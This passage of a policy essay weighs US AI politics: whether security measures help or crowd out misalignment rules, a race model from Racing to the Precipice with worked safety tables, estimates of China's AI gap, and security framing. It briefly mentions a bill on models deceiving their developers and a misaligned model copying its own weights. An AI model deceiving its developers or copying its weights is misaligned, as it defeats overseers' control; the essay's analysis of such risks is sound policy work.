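### An open door or a satisfied demand

The hopeful reading is that security measures build institutions that can take on misalignment later. CAISI already has testers and agreements with companies, and Congress could add deception to their work with a few lines of text. Obernolte sponsored the bill to make CAISI permanent and, a month later, one that covers models deceiving their developers. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their nuclear weapons, is an older precedent. Basumallik and colleagues recall that it began as an amendment to a defence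 bill. Hawks and doves could both vote for it, and it turned a former enemy into a partner.

The gloomier reading is that politicians who have done something about "AI risk" feel they have done enough. A senator can point to Trump's review when a voter asks about runaway AI, although the order never mentions that danger. The administration finished its framework about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and nothing public about the text suggests that officials added loss of control in that time. This is only weak evidence for the gloomier reading, because two weeks is a short time to rewrite an agreement between several agencies and the full text is secret.

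Both readings may overstate the security argument's influence. Binding rules on American companies have made slow progress whatever their purpose. China hawks strongly back the Chip Security Act, but it was still pending 19 months after its introduction, and the GAIN AI Act failed. If Trump and the industry resist nearly all binding rules, misalignment measures would have stalled even if nobody had raised the threat of Chinese spying.

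Events after a security measure passes would help tell these explanations apart. If the measure makes broader safety measures easier to pass, CAISI or the National Security Agency should start testing what models do unasked, and the review should happen earlier so that it covers internal use. Legislators who voted for the measure should also become more likely to cosponsor bills on loss of control than similar colleagues who voted against it. If the measure instead satisfies the demand for action, the legislators who voted for it should start citing it as a reason to wait. If opposition to regulation is the main obstacle, neither group of legislators should change much until the president or the majority in Congress does.

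A survey experiment could test whether knowing about one safety measure makes voters less likely to support another. Researchers would tell only a random half of the sample that the government already reviews powerful models for cyber risks, then ask everyone whether they support compulsory tests for loss of control.

An earlier sign may come from the report that the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee must send Congress by January 31, 2027. The law calls for it to cover both human control of advanced AI and the plans of America's adversaries. But when Banks wrote to Hegseth about the committee in March 2026, the topics he suggested were about competition with China.

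## Does talk of beating China make a dangerous race more likely?

Hostile talk about China could make an AI race more dangerous, while a larger American lead could make it safer. The same simple model supports both conclusions, so it can't settle the dispute between people who blame race talk and people who want a bigger lead. The evidence from real decisions is mixed. Fear of losing to China helped produce the 2022 chip controls, but when Trump cited China in September 2026 to argue against a slowdown, he was defending a position he already held.

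### A race in which caution costs speed

*Race dynamics* are the pressure on rivals to cut safety because each fears the other will build powerful AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

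A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the other team builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or *enmity*, is how much it dislikes the other team's success. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. Once the leader has chosen *s*, the team behind has two options:

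- It can let the leader win. It then expects *s* × (1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then expects almost *s* − *D*.

Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

*s* − *D* ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D* ÷ *e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D* ÷ *e*, or 1 if *D* ÷ *e* is larger than 1. This is the most safety it can choose without losing the race, and choosing less would add risk without any benefit.

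| Lead (*D*) | Safety at *e* = 0.25 | Safety at *e* = 0.5 | Safety at *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.25 to 1 cuts the leader's safety from 0.8 to 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%, although neither team has become better or worse at building AI. This is the case against hostile talk. The case for chip controls is that, at any level of enmity, a larger lead makes the leader safer until the leader reaches full safety. A policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity leaves the chance of disaster unchanged.

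In the model, disaster can also be more likely when the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose both teams have the maximum enmity and chance sets their capabilities somewhere between 0 and 1. If both teams know both capabilities, the probability of disaster averages 67%. If neither team knows even its own capability, the probability is 50%, because nobody can see when the race is close. An accurate news story that China has almost caught up could therefore increase the danger.

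### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't connect a president's speech to *e*. The people who decide how long to test an AI system are mostly company managers, who may worry more about market share than about China. If the leading developer's closest competitor is American, neither friendlier words about China nor tighter chip controls would change *D* much.

The model has no government either, but adding one is easy. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2. If the leader is American and a law requires safety of at least 0.6, a Chinese rival can overtake it with safety of just under 0.4. The United States then loses the race, as opponents of regulation predict, but the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 60%. Whether the law was a mistake depends on whether a Chinese success would really be as bad as a disaster, which is what an enmity of 1 means.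 With enmity of 0.25, the leader would choose safety of 0.8 anyway, so the law would make no difference.

The race in the model also ends when one team wins. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that whether AI is a race depends partly on whether it turns out to be a super-weapon. Getting the atomic bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second or third made much difference in the Cold War. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* argues that winning by a year or two would only postpone the problem if the loser carried on, because the loser would soon build its own powerful AI, perhaps a dangerous one.

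Finally, the leader in the model gains nothing from being further ahead than it needs to be, so it uses its whole advantage for safety. A real company can also use its advantage to develop new products.

### How words could start a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of both an AI race and talk of one. Competitors who believe they are in a race may cut corners, even if nobody is racing against them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the real danger for each country was a rush to deploy unsafe systems, rather than falling behind.

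The usual explanation of how such talk might make a race more likely is the *security dilemma*, in which one country's defensive preparations look like a threat to another. Arbel and Tokson (2026) apply it to AI in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. In their account, American leaders announce that they must dominate the technology. Chinese leaders can't tell whether this is a slogan or a plan, so they invest more. Americans then point to the investment as proof that the race was real all along. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* adds that China might even act first to prevent Western domination if it took the threat seriously.

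The argument that talk of beating China makes a dangerous race more likely is strongest if China would not otherwise be racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that Chinese strategy prioritizes long-term development, while American companies pursue superintelligence. Transformer's later article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on joint work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, points out that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions artificial general intelligence. The latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore" paths to it. The Chinese government has also not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build artificial general intelligence would probably require.

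Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that China is running "several different AI races", with more attention to things like efficiency. But DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building artificial general intelligence, and a secret military programme would not appear in a published plan. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that China is obviously sprinting towards superintelligence, but it doesn't show that China won't start.

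Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, takes a different approach and asks whether dropping safety rules would make a country more secure even if the race is real. Abiri calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it:

1. A lead lasts long enough to be worth having.
2. Safety rules slow companies down considerably.
3. The extra speed improves security by more than the missing rules reduce it.

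Abiri counters the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson explain that leads are so short because the company in front shows its competitors which approaches work. OpenAI kept quiet about how it had built o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. But the release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

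Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because the know-how is in factories and experienced workers and is hard to copy. This weakens the case for rushing out models and strengthens the case for controlling chips.

Abiri's reply to the second assumption is less convincing. Environmental standards may well have helped electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD, but those rules favoured a particular product, and a rule that makes a company test a model for three months does not. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a better reply, which is that accidents also waste time. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Careful testing that prevented such setbacks might add little time overall.

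### Would the rivalry exist anyway?

China hawks reply that the two countries compete because they want different things. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, attributes the technological competition to "divergent preferences" about how to organize the world, and argues that China has a long record of enjoying the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. If they are right, hostility was high before anyone used the word "race", and politer speeches would lower it only slightly. Graylin takes a middle position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepting that the competition is real but questioning whether the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would win a permanent advantage.

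In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for an enormous expansion of American computing power and energy supply to stay ahead of China. He argued that a comfortable lead would leave time to solve safety problems, while a neck-and-neck race would not. Transformer observes that the essay was also an investment thesis, because Aschenbrenner soon started a hedge fund that buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies. His financial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

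Dario Amodei has made a similar case for export controls. In 2024 he proposed that democracies build AI quickly together, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined them. After DeepSeek's R1 appeared to show that the controls had failed, his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, quoted by ChinaTalk, argued that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important". This fits the model, in which a small *D* means little safety, because *D* would be small if a Chinese company had nearly caught up.

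But someone has to use the time that a lead provides. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that earlier proposals for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of 2023. He argued that they now could, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability might greatly reduce the risk. His two policies therefore depend on each other, since chip controls are supposed to preserve the lead and slower development is supposed to use it for safety.

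Trump agreed that a lead matters but did not accept the slower development. The Associated Press reported that he thought winning would itself help deal with the risks. In the model, winning helps only if the winner chooses to be careful, and Trump did not explain in his remarks why American companies would be careful.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what "leading in AI" means: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long? A small advantage on a test of programming skill doesn't automatically become military power, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, Bauschard asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control it. This is the hardest question for people who want a lead for safety's sake, because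 the more decisive they think AI will be, the less they can assume it will stay under control.

Another argument for moving fast doesn't depend on beating anyone. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes conflicting views on whether the race itself or the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence is more dangerous. If the uncertain period is more dangerous, because each government fears that the other is about to gain a decisive weapon, then a slowdown would prolong the danger unless it also made the two governments less uncertain about each other.

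### How far behind is China?

The size of the US lead over China in AI depends heavily on what one measures. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* that the gap had varied between 4 and 14 months. In May, Anthropic put it at several months or more. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) report differences in performance. Parrack compares computing power, as does Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) for individual data centres.

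| What it compares | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Release of equally capable models | China 7 months behind on average since 2023 | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
| Performance of the best models | China 9% behind in May 2026, 6% in June | ChinaTechNews, citing Bloomberg Intelligence |
| Performance of the best models | China about 3% behind | China Daily, October 2026 |
| Total computing power for AI | United States ahead by about 9 to 1 | Parrack, October 2026 |
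| One of China's largest AI data centres and the world's largest, in Tennessee | The Chinese one has about 7% of the capacity | Epoch AI, November 2026 |

The shrinking percentage gap can be misleading. Suppose an American model answers 80% of a test correctly and a Chinese one 72%, so the Chinese score is 10% lower. Later they score 97% and 94%, and the Chinese score is only about 3% lower. But the Chinese model has gone from making 1.4 times as many mistakes as the American one to making twice as many. As scores approach the maximum, the percentage gap has to shrink, whatever happens to the underlying abilities. Another reason for caution is that China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to report good news, although the estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence also show the gap shrinking. In *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), the China specialist Samm Sacks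 calls the American lead "narrow and fragile".

The *D* in the model is the difference in capability before either side decides how careful to be, and none of these figures measures it exactly. Tests compare finished models, which already reflect that decision. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, according to Anthropic. If Chinese companies spend less time on safety, their models come out sooner, and the measured gap understates the American advantage. Computing power may therefore be the better guide to how careful the United States can be without falling behind.

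Parrack argues that the United States has enough of a lead in computing power to slow down without falling behind. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its closest Chinese counterpart. Because researchers can't run every experiment at the same time, this might make the American company's research only about 1.9 times as fast if both companies' AI systems were equally good. The American company could then match its rival's pace with less than 30% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If the United States wanted to stay ahead, it could set its research budget at twice China's.

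The calculation assumes that chip controls hold and that China doesn't pool several companies' chips for one project. Parrack discusses both assumptions. The calculation also assumes that someone decides for all American companies how much they spend on research, whereas each company currently decides for itself while watching what the others do.

### Reason or excuse?

A politician may cite China because fear of China changed their decision, or because citing it makes a position they already held sound patriotic. If they changed course after hearing the argument, or accepted sacrifices to act on it, that would suggest the fear mattered.

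The 2022 chip controls are the best example of race talk that changed policy. Transformer traces them to a small group of officials and researchers who moved between think tanks, a national commission on AI and the White House. A year earlier the commission, led by Eric Schmidt, had warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The controls cost American chipmakers sales, so the Biden administration was hardly using China to give the industry what it wanted. Officials also had military reasons, and some might have supported the controls without believing in a race to artificial general intelligence.

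Other cases look more like excuses. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors while answering for the misuse of Facebook users' data. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws shows that this is an exaggeration, but it explains why so many people cite China to get what they want.

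Trump had begun removing AI rules on his first day back in office, so he wasn't changing course when he used China to argue against Amodei's proposal in September 2026. His decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China is also odd for a president whose main fear is that China might win. But it doesn't prove that the fear is insincere, because his adviser David Sacks defines winning as a world that runs on American technology, and by that definition selling chips can be part of the race.

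The other reactions that week suggest that opponents of a slowdown could have made their case without mentioning China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies also dismissed the safety concerns as exaggerated or self-serving. David Sacks's reply, that worried companies could slow down by themselves, didn't depend on the China argument either. That argument did not persuade Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, who called for "decisive action" to slow development. It appealed more to people who already agreed with Trump, such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

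The reaction to Amodei's second essay, in November, was similar. Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors, and Anthropic began testing a 14-day version on itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", an objection that doesn't depend on China and means that a company wants rules that favor it over its competitors.

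If the China argument makes legislators less afraid to vote against a safety law, it weakens safety even if the person making it is only using it as an excuse. In the 2024 survey for Newt Gingrich's group, support for limits on AI fell by 16 points after voters answered questions about China. Arbel and Tokson similarly write that companies can use the race as a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety.

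Democrats have also begun to combine a hard line on China with calls for a slowdown. Popli (2026) reports in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* that on December 7, 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause in developing advanced AI models, building data centres and selling chips to China. Her position shows that a politician can be wary of China without favouring speed. In terms of the model, she wants to preserve *D* and use it for safety.

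### What do Chinese leaders react to?

If American talk of beating China makes the race more dangerous, it should affect Chinese decisions, but there is little evidence that it does. The most direct example comes from the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, held as the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told Samm Sacks that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Critics of race talk predict this effect, but this is one person's account, and nobody has shown that a Chinese safety rule failed because of such talk.

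American technology may alarm China more than American speeches do. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Friendlier wording in the announcement would not have changed the model's capabilities. People who distrust the speaker can also see a threat in a conciliatory proposal. When Amodei proposed slowing down, Chinese state media called the idea containment.

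China's draft export controls of October 2026 are harder to interpret. The commerce ministry proposed restricting 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft looks like a reply to American controls. It came a month after Trump's remarks about winning, but officials usually need longer than that to draw up such a list. They also named preventing misuse as one of their aims, and China has more to protect now that its models are close to the best American ones.

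The draft's details don't suggest panic either. It exempts technology made public through open-source releases or papers, and foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. A government that expected a decisive race would probably keep more to itself. The draft is better evidence that each country copies the other's controls than that speeches drive Chinese policy.

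### Does protection framing carry the same risk?

Protection framing also presents China as a rival, but it includes no call for faster AI development. Guarding model weights only stops Chinese companies from stealing them, whereas chip controls limit what those companies can build. Chinese leaders therefore have less reason to see better security at an American data centre as a threat, although they may dislike the accusation of theft.

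The arguments used to win support for those locks can still raise enmity. Suppose better security increases the American lead from 0.1 to 0.15, because China can no longer catch up by copying, while talk of Chinese spies raises enmity from 0.3 to 0.4. The leader's safety then rises from 0.33 to 0.375. If the same talk instead raises enmity to 0.6, safety falls to 0.25, and the United States would have been safer without the campaign. Nobody has measured either change, so these numbers only illustrate how one effect can outweigh the other.

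Advocates may be able to get security measures adopted without encouraging hostility toward China. Measures that stop a Chinese spy also stop a criminal or a misaligned model, so advocates can describe the danger as "anyone who tries to steal or copy the model". They may lose little support by doing this, since polls have shown little sign that mentioning a foreign threat makes Republicans more favourable to safety measures.

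Defensive measures also turn into racing quite easily. In July 2026 Anthropic complained that Chinese companies were catching up through unauthorised distillation. It asked for tighter export controls at the same time, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). The complaint was about copying, but tighter controls would also slow China's own research. Anthropic had already stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as Chhabra told the Senate. Each step has a defensive purpose, but a Chinese official could reasonably see them all as an attempt to hold China back.

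In the model, teams that know less about each other take fewer risks, which is a reason to guard research closely. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust that rivals need to agree on limits.

The fear of theft can also be an argument for slowing down. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that AI companies are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state. A spy who copied a model's weights could erase a lead of several months overnight, so a company that rushes ahead with poor security may be developing technology for China to steal. On this view, companies should take the time to secure their models before they build much stronger ones. A China hawk could accept that argument without worrying about misalignment.
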